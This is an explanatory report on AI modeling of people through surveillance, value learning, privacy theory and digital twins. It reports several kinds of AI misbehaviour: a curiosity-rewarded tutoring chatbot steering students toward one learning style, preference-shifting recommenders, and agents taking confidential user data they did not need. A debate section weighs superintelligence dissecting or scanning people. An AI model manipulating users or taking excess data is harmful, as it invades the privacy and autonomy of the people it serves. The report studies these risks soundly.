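# Pervasive surveillance as a way for AI to model people

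## Ways an AI can learn about people

An AI system that works with people needs to anticipate them. A chatbot infers what its user is asking for, and a shopping site predicts what a customer will buy next. These systems do this with a human model, which is a representation of what people do, think or want. The term comes from the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant, whose *Thoughts on Human Models* uses it for both models of what people value and models of how they think and behave.

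Most models of people use traces, the records people leave behind, such as text, purchases, clicks and survey answers. Traces are easy to collect because they already exist, but they are incomplete because nobody records most of what they do. An AI that has read everything a person ever wrote might therefore still predict that person poorly and need other data.

An AI could learn more about a person by more thoroughly analyzing the traces they leave behind, watching them more closely, or experimenting on their body or brain. The extreme form of watching is pervasive surveillance, the continuous collection of data about people across many parts of life, whether or not anyone suspects them of anything.

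### Reading, watching and experimenting

Further analysis of the records people leave sometimes helps an AI predict them. *Beyond Recall* (2026) describes a test in which a language model had to predict how 14 historical people who left autobiographies would respond in passages it had not seen. For the nine people the model had little knowledge of, a short description of how the person reasons raised its scores by 0.89 points on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. The description added little or slightly lowered the scores when the model already had good knowledge of the person, as with Benjamin Franklin.

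Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues got a less encouraging result in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026). They gave four language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models try to answer a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person would. The posts did not reliably improve accuracy. On openness, one of the five traits, the small model Gemma's average error was 0.49 points with the posts and 0.47 without them. The posts did reduce GPT-4's error on that trait, but the error was about 1.1 points for the least open quarter of people and 0.2 for the most open, so GPT-4 was mostly accurate for people who resembled its default guess. Adding more of a person's text did not steadily reduce the error either. However, the posts came to only about 870 words a person, and GPT-4 was an old model by 2026, so the result does not show how well a current system could do with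 a lifetime of writing.

How much an AI can learn about a person from data depends on what it is trying to predict. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), a test built on people's transaction histories, a modest amount of history gave most of the benefit for predicting beliefs, while predictions of individual trades kept improving as the history grew. Imitating a whole person is harder. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) cites earlier work on digital twins, language models set up to answer as one particular person, in which the twins' answers correlated with that person's own at only 0.20 on average across 164 outcomes.

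One argument for watching people more closely is that their writing leaves out much of what they do. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* that language models see us "through a narrow keyhole". They recorded a month of phone use by 20 people, about 1,800 hours of screen time, and trained a model to predict what each person would do next. About 17% of the predicted sequences matched the person's real actions well, rising to 26% when the researchers kept only the model's most confident predictions.

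In *NextMe-800*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) watched one person far more closely. A volunteer wore camera glasses over 126 days, recording almost 800 hours of first-person video with sound and gaze direction. Software turned the video into written descriptions of events, and leading AI models used these to predict the next event, both for this volunteer and for six people in an older set of recordings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, repeating the last event scored 0.19. The leading models did modestly better, scoring between 0.32 and 0.34 even with three guesses each. As the models received more history, their predictions of larger activities stopped improving and their predictions of small actions eventually got worse. A system that could search the person's earlier records did no better than the others. Meng and colleagues suspect that people often switch tasks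 because something catches their eye, and a written description loses what they saw.

An AI could experiment on a person by changing something in them, such as by giving them a drug or stimulating part of their brain with magnetic pulses, and observing how their behavior changes. Many such experiments leave the person unharmed. Destructive study damages or ends the thing being studied, as dissecting a brain does. People disagree about whether a curious AI would ever prefer destructive study to watching.

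### Why an AI would want a finer model

One reason for an AI to learn about people is that it has to know what they want in order to act for them. People find it hard to write that down in full, so in value learning the system tries to infer it from evidence such as choices, ratings or conversations. Soares named this the "value learning problem", according to *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A coarse model is not enough, because people want different things. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives the example of a group of raters in which 60% like direct answers and 40% like answers with careful caveats. A model that learns from the average learns to be direct, which makes it a worse assistant for the 40%.

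Much of value learning relies on behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone acting and looks for the goal that best explains the actions. Ng and Russell's early methods, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the person acts optimally. Because people do not, later researchers allowed for random mistakes or particular biases. Many of them still assumed that a person's way of acting stays fixed, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) treats the person as still learning.

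Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that inferring what people want from what they do faces a more basic problem than slips and biases. Suppose the AI can already predict a person perfectly, so it knows their policy π, the action they would take in every situation. The AI tries to split π into a reward function R, which scores how much the person wants each thing, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions with whatever skill and bias the person has. The pair fits the evidence if p(R) = π.

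Too many combinations of what a person wants and how they act on it fit the same behavior. Someone who sets an alarm for six and snoozes it until seven every day may want to get up at six but lack the will, or may want to sleep until seven and like the feeling of putting off getting up. Both explanations predict the same mornings, but an AI trying to help would do opposite things depending on which one it used.

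Some of the pairs that fit are absurd:

- A planner that ignores R and always outputs π fits with R = 0. This person wants nothing.
- A planner that grabs the highest immediate reward fits if R gives 1 to whatever the person in fact does and 0 to everything else. This person never makes a mistake.
- Define −p as the planner that does with any R what p does with −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, and this person hates everything they seem to want and is hopeless at avoiding it.

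Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not the right one. Each explanation pairs a set of goals with a way of choosing actions, and they measure its simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. By that measure, absurd pairs are among the simplest, and the sign-flipped pair, which reverses both parts, is about as simple as the sensible one. This step is partly informal, since program length depends on the programming language, but the basic result does not depend on this step. Behaviour alone cannot determine what a person wants, so an AI also needs some assumption about what counts as a mistake. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree on them.

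More surveillance can improve the AI's estimate of a person's policy, π, without reducing its uncertainty about their reward function, R. Even if a good enough brain scanner could find the planner, somebody would still have to decide which parts of the brain's machinery produce wants and which produce errors, because a recording doesn't label them.

Researchers often overlook the difference between what people choose and what they value. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found no definition of values in 79% of the papers, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in. Their search began with four papers on training from human feedback, which tilts the sample towards preferences. Still, if researchers treat valuing something as simply choosing it, a better record of choices will always look like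 better knowledge of values.

An AI can use a more detailed model of people to serve them, but also to predict them for someone else's benefit or to influence them. Kumar and Garrabrant warn that a system with an accurate model of people needs little more to manipulate them, since it can predict what mistakes they will make and what they will overlook. They also describe a subtler problem. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a city and human experts check the plan. If the AI knows a lot about transit and little about the experts, a plan that looks good to them probably is good, but an AI with a detailed model of the experts may have found a plan that only looks good to them. For such reasons, Kumar and Garrabrant want more research on AI that works without human models, though they concede that this is hard because even a transit system has to meet people's needs.

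An AI may also learn about people without having any further use for the knowledge. Designers can reward a system for learning itself, which gives it a reason to study people simply because they are hard to predict.

### Damage and invasion are different scales

People tend to rank methods of study by how "invasive" they are, which can mean how far they enter the body or how much they intrude on the person. In medicine, the word usually has the first meaning. *What is an invasive procedure?* draws on a review of 3,946 papers and defines such a procedure as one that deliberately gains access to the body through a cut, a puncture or an instrument in a natural opening. Klein (2023), in *What does it mean to call a medical device invasive?*, argues that the word also carries a judgement about danger, disruption and intrusion, and that a device can intrude on mental or social space as well as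 physical space. Klein's examples include EEG, which picks up electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and fMRI, which tracks brain activity from outside with a magnetic scanner. Neither needs surgery, but both can give access to a person's mental life, which is an intrusion if the person does not want it.

Patients and doctors disagree even about what counts as invasive in the bodily sense. Klein cites interviews about a device that destroys a small piece of brain tissue with focused ultrasound. All the clinicians called it invasive, but only half of the patients did, and one patient said it was "not real surgery".

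From here on, this report separates the damage a method does to the body from how invasive it is. A method is invasive to the extent that it exposes what a person has reason to keep from others. We use "surgically invasive" for the medical meaning. The table places six methods on both scales. Wi-Fi sensing, the least familiar of them, infers people's movements from how their bodies disturb the radio signals in a room.

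| Method | Damage to the body | Reach into what the person keeps private |
|---|---|---|
| Reading published text | None | Low: the person chose to publish it |
| Linking databases | None | High: facts that a doctor, a shop and an employer each held alone now sit together |
| Wristband | Slight, such as irritated skin | Medium to high: pulse, sleep and movement, day and night |
| Wi-Fi sensing | None | High: movement inside the home, including that of visitors |
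| Brain scan | None or very slight | Anywhere from low to very high, depending on what software can decode from it |
| Dissection of the brain | Total | Low at present: tissue shows structure, and nobody can read a memory from it |

These are judgements, and a reader could shift several of them by a step. Published text can reveal more than its author intended, and a future science of the brain might move dissection to the top of the right-hand column. But no reasonable shift would make the two columns rise together. Linking databases can expose an illness or an affair without touching anyone's body, while removing an appendix requires deep cuts but reveals no secrets. Showing that a method leaves the body unharmed therefore addresses worries about injury, but not about privacy.

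### When information is in the wrong place

Whether a person has reason to withhold something depends on who would hear it. Under the theory of contextual integrity, which *Capable but Careless* (2026) credits to Nissenbaum, privacy is preserved when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five features of any such flow: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and the terms on which it is shared.

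*Say Something Else* (2026) gives the example of a detail that is appropriate to share with a close friend but risky to share with a manager. Suppose the detail is that Anna had a panic attack. She tells a friend in confidence, and the friend mentions it to Anna's manager. The information is the same, but the sender, the recipient and the terms have changed, so the second conversation breaches Anna's privacy although the first did not. Linking databases can breach her privacy in the same way on a large scale, even if she willingly gave each fact in them to somebody.

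Contextual integrity needs settings with known norms, and AI may have too few of them. An AI agent can act on one instruction across a person's mail, calendar and bank, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an open dispute over whether the theory should be revised, supplemented or replaced for such systems. An older dispute is about whether watching a person harms them even when the information is never passed on.

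### Three questions for each method

Very different methods can be compared by asking what each adds to the traces a person has already left, what it does to the person, and whether the person can refuse.

The camera glasses show how the answers can differ. Meng and colleagues compared AI models with one another and with simple repetition, but did not compare the video with the volunteer's messages or posts, so how much the glasses add to such traces remains unknown. The glasses caused no injury, but they captured about 39% of the volunteer's waking hours, at a resolution high enough to read text on a phone screen. The volunteer agreed to this and could stop, but the people the volunteer met had less control. The researchers masked faces, altered voices and promised to remove anyone who asked from later releases, but passers-by could ask only if they knew about the recording.

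People who leave traces are not guaranteed a right to refuse their use either. The Facebook posts that Di Cursi and colleagues used come from MyPersonality, a collection of data that users had volunteered for research. It closed in about 2018 over privacy concerns, around the time of the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had exploited Facebook data. Public websites still host a copy of part of the collection, covering 250 people. In 2026, language models answered personality questionnaires as 125 of them.

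## Would a curious AI watch people or take them apart?

In July 2023 Elon Musk, who had just started the AI company xAI, argued that an AI that values knowledge for its own sake would be safe for people. His critics replied that such an AI could get people killed.

### Musk's case for curiosity

Musk thinks a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would find people too interesting to lose. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that to such an AI "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", and that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined are probably less interesting than humanity. Musk preferred relying on an AI's curiosity to programming morality into it, because somebody would have to choose whose morality to use. He also feared that an AI trained to be good could easily become the opposite.

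Musk gave a fuller version in February 2026 on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why an AI would not find robots more interesting than people. Musk answered that getting rid of humanity would yield only a minuscule increase in robots or solar cells, and the extra robots would be copies of ones the AI already had. In exchange, the AI would lose the information humanity holds and never see how humanity might develop.

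This is a better argument than the remark about asteroids. An AI can survey a rock once, but a survey of everyone alive today would not contain what their grandchildren will invent or believe. Keeping people alive also uses little of the energy available to an AI that can leave Earth, since the planet receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. On this view, the AI gives up almost nothing by waiting, while killing people permanently ends a line of research.

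Patel objected that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were rigorous about physics, and that did not make their governments safe to empower. He also said that people want to understand the universe too, yet they are not expanding the territory of chimpanzees. Musk replied that people have set up protected zones for chimpanzees when they could have exterminated them. That is a modest hope, because animals in a reserve stay alive and researchers can watch them, but the animals have no say in its boundaries. Musk also conceded that his claims were only probabilities, and that an AI might not adhere to the mission he gives it.

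Musk still held this position in October 2026, when he spoke to his biographer Walter Isaacson. In Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), an edited Chinese translation of the interview, he names truth-seeking and curiosity as the most important principles for making AI safe. But according to Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial*, he thought humans could not stay in charge once there is a million times more digital than biological intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says 'people will find ways to be happy'* describes his remark "I hope AI is nice to us" as a joke.

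xAI has other safety work, and Musk told Patel that its engineers are building tools to trace where a model's thinking goes wrong. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that the company's former safety team had left. Musk's response was that safety is everyone's job at xAI.

### Dissecting a few and simulating the rest

Scott Alexander replied to Musk within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He pointed out that scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely benefit. An AI that finds people interesting might find their suffering more interesting than their happiness, or keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might also lose interest. Scientists have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, and once they knew, they went back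 to testing how long rats struggle before drowning.

Alexander also doubted that leaving society intact is an efficient way to study it. An AI might do better to dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles, and then simulate people in any situation it likes. Where a rough answer is enough, the simulated people could be as crude as the citizens of the computer game SimCity. This answers Musk's point about lost information, because an AI with good simulations could watch many variations of humanity's future.

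The simulations would have to be very good, though. An AI might learn how brains work in general from a few thousand dissections, but it would not learn what the other eight billion people remember or whom they know. It would need those details too to simulate the actual future of humanity, and Alexander himself predicts that it would scan everyone before vaporizing them. So Musk's argument is strongest while the AI's records of people are poor. The more completely an AI has recorded people, the less it loses by destroying them, so thorough surveillance would be a step towards dissection instead of a substitute for it.

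Alexander also objects that nobody knows how to build a curious AI. Developers can reward an AI for acting curious, but several goals would produce the same behavior in training. An AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system would explore eagerly at first, but might later empty the solar system so that there was nothing left to be unsure about. An AI that is curious only about things that already exist might forbid people to have children. An AI drawn to complexity might prefer random noise to people, since noise is more complex.

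The worry about noise applies to some designs more than others. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes two established ways to make a program curious. One rewards the program for reaching outcomes it cannot yet predict, which always include noise. The other rewards it for becoming less uncertain about how its surroundings work, so it gets no reward for watching noise, which teaches it nothing. Under the second method, people would be a fairly good source of reward for as long as the AI still had something to learn about them.

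Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, think that people would not do well enough under any such rule. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an AI that loves symmetry. People are symmetrical, but the AI could rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical. Even if it had an odd taste that only human bodies could satisfy, it would do best by cloning the most symmetrical person and storing the copies using few resources. Farmers who wanted eggs did something similar to chickens, and kept chickens only because nobody had a better way to make eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares say that free and healthy people would likewise not be the best way for an AI to score highly on whatever measure of truth it pursued.

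*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* applies this to fascination as well. An AI that liked studying minds could build more fascinating ones. If it cared about history, it might keep people's brains in amber, or a digital file of how their atoms used to be arranged.

Musk and his critics disagree partly because they compare humanity with different things. Musk compares it with a few more identical robots, and a curious AI would easily find humanity more interesting than those. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with the best thing an AI could make out of the same matter, which would almost certainly be more interesting than humanity. Musk replied to Patel that an AI should want many types of mind as well as many copies. That would give it a reason to keep some people, but not to keep eight billion of them or to leave them free.

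The behavior of xAI's chatbot, Grok, is weaker evidence than either side's arguments. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok later called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The episode supports Alexander's point that instructions can produce behavior the developer didn't intend. But Grok was following a few lines of text, and nobody had trained it to be curious about people.

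### Studying people because it is useful

An AI can investigate the world without being curious. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast curiosity, which treats learning as a pleasure, with estimating the value of information, which is how much a further observation would improve a decision compared with what the observation costs. For a single decision,

net value = (expected result of the best choice after looking) − (expected result of the best choice now) − (cost of looking)

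Suppose a café's AI guesses whether a customer wants tea or coffee and is right 60% of the time. Checking the customer's past orders would make it right 90% of the time. If a correct guess is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, checking adds 0.3 on average, so the AI should check unless the downsides of checking outweigh that gain. Once it has checked, further information can add at most 0.1 on average, because only 10% of the guesses are still wrong.

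An AI that reasons this way stops investigating when the answers stop mattering. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then make the best one forever. They think most superintelligences would treat knowledge this way because doing so is more efficient than being curious. Such an AI would have no reason to pry into people once it could predict them well enough for its purposes. It would also have no reason to keep them unless it cared about them in some other way.

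The formula also implies that if looking uses no resources, its net value can never be negative, because the AI can always ignore what it sees and choose as it would have anyway. The AI then has no reason to leave any of a person's data uncollected. It will hold back only if someone makes it count the person's loss of privacy against the value of looking.

### Comparing watching with dissection

Watching people lets an AI measure the same person again after a new job or an illness, which dissection would make impossible. People also behave more naturally at home than in a laboratory, although they may act differently if they know they are being watched. Sensors are cheap, and many people already buy and wear them. People would also resist being watched far less than being killed.

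How much these advantages matter depends on the size of the gains and losses, which nobody has measured for a superintelligence. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an AI has learned what it can from sensors, and its remaining error in predicting people is 0.20, where 0 is perfect. Dissection would cut the error by 0.05. Losing all future observation of people would be as bad for the AI as a 0.08 increase in error.

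| What the AI does | Gain from dissection | Cost in lost observation | Net, before any resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps watching everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dissects everyone | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| Dissects one person in a thousand | 0.05 | 0.00008 | 0.04992 |
| Dissects 4,000 of 8 billion people | 0.05 | 0.00000004 | Almost exactly 0.05 |

With these numbers, Musk is right that a curious AI would not destroy humanity, and Alexander is right that it would dissect some people. The sample can be small because what the AI learns from one brain helps it predict other people. If it dissects one person in a thousand, only 0.16% of the possible gain has to carry over to everyone else for the AI to gain more than it loses.

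Resistance could change the result. One person in a thousand is eight million people, and the rest would notice. They might smash sensors, lie to the AI or try to switch it off. If the AI lost more than about 0.05 this way, it would do better to keep watching. If the only danger to the AI were that people managed to end all observation, a loss of 0.08, the chance of that would have to be above 62% to deter it. An AI with other plans that depend on staying switched on would be easier to deter. Resistance would not deter a superintelligence that nobody could switch off, so resistance protects people least against the kind of AI that Musk was talking about.

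A better argument for watching is that the AI may not need to kill anyone to get the 0.05. About 60 million people die every year, and some of them leave their brains to science. An AI that could wait would learn most of what dissection can teach from these donated brains. Recordings from living brains might supply part of it too. If donors and recordings together provided four fifths of the gain, killing people would add only 0.01, and it would take much less resistance to outweigh that gain. These alternatives matter only to an AI that is patient or that gives some weight to the harm of killing. If the AI wants the last 0.01 and nobody can stop it, the calculation still favors dissecting a few thousand people.

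### Whether watching would be enough

An AI that chose to watch people might not be satisfied for long, because watching often cannot show what causes what. Suppose that half of all weeks are stressful and that sleep has no effect on arguing. In a stressful week, people sleep badly on 80% of nights and argue on 60% of days. In a calm week, they do each 20% of the time. An AI that only watched would find that people argue on 52% of days after a bad night and 28% of days after a good one, so bad sleep would seem to cause arguments. If it instead woke people at random, they would argue on 40% of days whether or not it had woken them, and it would learn that sleep was not the cause.

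More surveillance can solve some of these problems. An AI that also recorded people's workloads could compare equally stressful weeks, and the apparent effect of sleep would vanish. It could also look for accidents that resemble experiments, such as a fire alarm that wakes one side of a street. But it can never be sure that it has recorded every hidden cause. Some situations also never come up by chance, so the AI has to create them to learn what a person would do in them.

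Most experiments of this kind would injure nobody. Shops and websites already show different customers different prices or layouts to see how they respond, and a chatbot can run a test by rewording a question. But being experimented on differs from being watched, because the AI arranges part of a day that would otherwise have been the person's own, and the person is unlikely to know it.

Experiments would not settle what people value either. They can help an AI learn what a person would do, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even for an AI that already knows this perfectly. Dissection doesn't avoid the problem, for the same reason a brain scan doesn't. An AI that estimates the value of information might notice that more data wouldn't help and stop, but one that is curious about people's values could go on collecting data forever without getting an answer.

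A system can also improve its predictions by changing the people it predicts. Suppose a listener chooses jazz, folk or rock equally often, so a music app can guess the next choice correctly a third of the time. If the app plays so much jazz that the listener comes to choose it 90% of the time, its guesses will be right 90% of the time, although it has learned nothing about the listener's original tastes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument about social media in *Human Compatible* (2019). A program that selects posts to get clicks can get more of them by making its users more predictable, and Russell suggested that people with extreme political views are easier to predict.

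Carroll, Russell, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied a similar incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A recommender that plans far ahead can gain by shifting its users' preferences towards things that are easier to supply. In tests on simulated users, recommenders trained to keep those shifts within safe limits avoided manipulating users and still held their attention. The results do not show how far a recommender could shift real people's preferences.

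Dissection and manipulation can both leave an AI with better predictions and fewer of the people it set out to understand. Manipulation takes far fewer resources and provokes less resistance, so it is the more likely of the two if the calculations above are any guide.

### A chatbot with a small drive to learn about its user

Wan's team at Google DeepMind and two universities trained a chatbot that had a mild version of the drive Musk describes. Wan and colleagues wanted it to adapt to people it knew nothing about, so they rewarded it for working out what kind of person it was talking to. After each exchange, a separate language model read the conversation and estimated the probability of each type of user. The main version of the reward was

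reward for turn *t* = p<sub>t+1</sub>(u\*) − p<sub>t</sub>(u\*)

where u\* is the user's true type and p<sub>t</sub>(u\*) is the probability that the second model gave to that type before the turn. If a question raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the chatbot earns 0.4. The researchers multiplied this by nine and added it to the chatbot's ordinary reward for good conversation.

The formula rewards only improvement, so the chatbot's total reward depends on where the probability starts and ends, and it gains nothing by dragging out the conversation. When the researchers instead rewarded it every turn for its current accuracy, it learned to keep people talking. With the right discounting, a bonus for improvement provably leaves the best possible strategy unchanged and can only make it easier to find. In practice, training rarely finds the best possible strategy, and the bonus clearly changed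 what the chatbot did.

In the first of two test settings, the chatbot taught a school topic to a simulated student who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. The chatbot with the main reward learned to ask about this preference in its opening turn. An ordinary chatbot didn't ask then, and found out mainly when students happened to mention it. Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then compared pairs of lessons. The table shows how often each version beat the ordinary chatbot.

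| What the extra reward paid for | Better adapted to the student | Better conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the probability of the true type | 75% | 40% |
| Rise in the logarithm of that probability | 74% | 58% |
| Probability of the true type, every turn | 63% | 41% |
| Certainty about any type, every turn | 48% | 65% |

The most instructive version is the one in the last row. Its reward depended only on how sure the second model was, not on the student's true type, so the chatbot could earn it by making every student look the same. It did so by pushing hands-on lessons on everyone. It beat the ordinary chatbot at adapting to students 96% of the time among those who liked hands-on work, but 0.5% of the time among those who liked stories. In one sample lesson, the student says they love stories and games. The chatbot replies that it prefers hands-on learning too and suggests building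 experiments. The student then says they learn best by doing things, and the two model the circulatory system with playdough.

Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior", and it is close to what Russell warned about. The students were language models of only two types, and language models tend to be agreeable, so a real child might have insisted on a story. Still, this version won 65% of the comparisons on conversation quality, which is worrying because a judge who looks only at whether a lesson is lively can miss that the teacher has overridden the student.

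The obvious remedy is to reward accuracy instead of certainty, but that requires knowing the user's true type. The researchers knew it because they had assigned it. A company training a chatbot this way on real customers would have to learn each customer's type from questionnaires, purchase records or something more intrusive, so the safer reward also gives the company a reason to collect more data.

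The second setting was a fitness adviser. Each simulated customer had 20 attributes, from age and income to pets and political views, but only five of them determined which of eight exercise plans was best. The researchers report a result only for a scripted adviser, which chose the best plan 88% of the time, and not for any chatbot trained with the curiosity reward. The script is an example of valuing information for its use. It asks first about age and injuries, then whether the customer likes being outdoors, and never about politics or pets. If the customer is injured, it stops after these questions because no other answer could change the plan.

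### Agents that take more than they need

Ordinary AI agents, which are not rewarded for curiosity, are less disciplined than that script. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 55 invented tasks that each required one missing fact about the user. To book a ride from the airport, for example, an agent needed the arrival terminal. It could ask the user, look at a public flight-tracking page or open the user's private travel account, which also held passport details. All three options gave the same answer, and the agent could see all of them before choosing.

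The agents opened the confidential source in 30% of the runs in which they completed the task. When the user was unavailable, the figure rose to 45%, even though the public page still had the answer. Telling the agents a task was urgent made no detectable difference.

Agents also take too much data when they have chosen the right source. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 cases. In one, the agent needs two blood-sugar results and can request either those two fields or the patient's whole record, which includes a home address and national identity number. The share of cases in which an agent took in sensitive data it did not need ranged from 7% for a small Llama model to 52% for Claude Sonnet 4. The standard was strict, since data counted as unnecessary if it would only help an agent double-check its work. The newest models tested date from late 2025,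 so current agents may do better or worse.

Agents that completed more tasks generally took more data they didn't need, with a correlation of 0.82 across the ten agents. But an agent could perform well without often taking unnecessary data. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each completed about 86% of the tasks, and GPT-5.1 took unnecessary data in only 21% of cases. The task in every case could be completed without it.

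AI agents then pass much of this data to outside tools. In the tests for *ToolMinimize* (2026), agents sent an average of 5.9 sensitive items with each tool call, and about 3.7 of them were unnecessary. Even requests about travel and money included health details.

The agents may make broad requests because these take no more effort than narrow ones and might turn out to help. That is a simpler explanation than a desire to know about people, which none of this evidence shows. If it is right, agents should take less when they have a reason to protect privacy, and to some extent they do. Biéchy and colleagues found that telling agents to prefer the least intrusive source cut their use of confidential sources by only about one percentage point. Labeling each source by how intrusive it was cut that use by seven points, and combining the labels with the instruction cut it by 15 points, or about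 half.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a privacy instruction, which lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of taking unnecessary data from 48% to 36%. Warnings inside the files were unreliable. GPT-5.1 sometimes noted in its reasoning that a file was confidential and still read it. The researchers recommend restricting what an agent's tools can return, so that an agent requesting a patient's blood sugar never receives the patient's address.

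## Digital twins: how well existing records predict a person

An agent that takes more data than its task needs may learn little from the extra. Researchers can measure this with digital twins by varying how much information about a person they give a language model and comparing its answers with the person's own. The better a twin predicts someone from existing records, the less an AI could gain by watching that person more closely.

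### How to build and score a twin

Most researchers build a twin by putting a person's records, such as survey answers, an interview or social media posts, into a language model's prompt. They can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples of how people answered. These examples usually come from many people, so the prompt still has to supply the details about the individual.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, collected records for this purpose from 2,058 people in the United States. Each person answered 500 questions in three rounds, covering personality, reasoning, attitudes to money and 14 demographic facts such as age, income and religion. The twins then had to predict how the person had responded to 16 classic experiments on human bias and a shopping task, which the researchers left out of the prompt. They scored each prediction by its distance from the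 person's real answer:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| ÷ range of the scale

A twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answered 5 is off by one step out of six, so it scores 83.3%. The twins averaged 71.72%.

People do not always repeat their own answers, so Toubia and colleagues asked participants the same questions again in a fourth round. Participants matched their earlier answers with 81.72% accuracy, and the twins reached 87.67% of this test-retest level. Random guessing scored 59.17%, or 72% of the test-retest level, so the twins covered a little over half of the gap between guessing and people's own consistency.

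The test-retest level is a useful comparison, but a twin can exceed it. Suppose someone would say on 90% of days that most people can be trusted. If a researcher asks on two different days, the answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A twin that always predicts "yes" is right 90% of the time. The twin scores higher because it has to match only one noisy answer, while a retest compares two.

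Accuracy also doesn't show whether twins can tell people apart. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control from 1 to 7. One answers 2 and the other 4. Twins that know only demographics might answer 3 for both. Each twin is one point off, an accuracy of 0.833, but their identical answers don't show which person feels less in control. Twins with fuller records might answer 3 and 5, which is equally accurate but puts the two people in the right order.

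For each question, researchers measure how well digital twins preserve the ordering of people's answers by correlating those answers with the twins' answers. The correlation is near 1 if people who give higher answers also have twins who give higher answers, and near 0 if the twins' answers carry no information about how people differ. A model of the average person can score well on accuracy, but modeling individuals also requires a high correlation.

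### Questions unlike the record

Peng's team ran 19 new studies with *Twin-2K-500* participants, on topics such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods and sharing news. The researchers compared the answers of the 1,784 people who took part with those of their digital twins.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
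| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| The full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Hundreds of answers about someone's personality, reasoning and finances raised a digital twin's accuracy by 0.002 over demographics alone, a difference well within chance. They improved correlation more, though it stayed weak. The twins' answers also varied too little. On average, a twin with the full record gave answers closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own.

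A twin can fail in this way and still be useful for studying groups. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, rebuilt 12 behavioral studies from the same data and found that twins could reproduce the average effect of an experiment while revealing little about which people differed from the average. Randomly shuffling such twins among the people they model would leave the average unchanged. A shop might still use them to set one price for everybody, but it would learn little about the most each customer would pay.

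### Questions like the record

In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 participants in Germany's Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984 and covers work, income, health, family and housing. They tested the twins on 183 questions kept out of the prompts. The best correlation was 0.590, about three times what Peng and colleagues found, and the best accuracy was 78.8%. Both results came from small open-weight models that run on a single graphics chip.

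Kinzinger and Hartmann also varied the size of the record. The table shows the results for the setup with the best correlation, in which the model Qwen 3 reasoned before answering.

| Answers in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| 38 demographic answers | 0.717 | 0.299 |
| 220 | 0.707 | 0.359 |
| 402 | 0.735 | 0.468 |
| 584 | 0.753 | 0.565 |
| 766 | 0.767 | 0.590 |

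Most of the gain came in the middle of the range of record sizes. The last 182 answers raised the correlation by only 0.006, averaged over all three models and every prompt design. Adding questions in random order gave much the same curve, so later answers added less not just because Kinzinger and Hartmann had put the questions that best separate people first. The extra answers helped most where a person's answer was unusual. Accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points between the smallest and largest records on the questions that were hardest for a model without any record, and by 2.2 points on the easiest.

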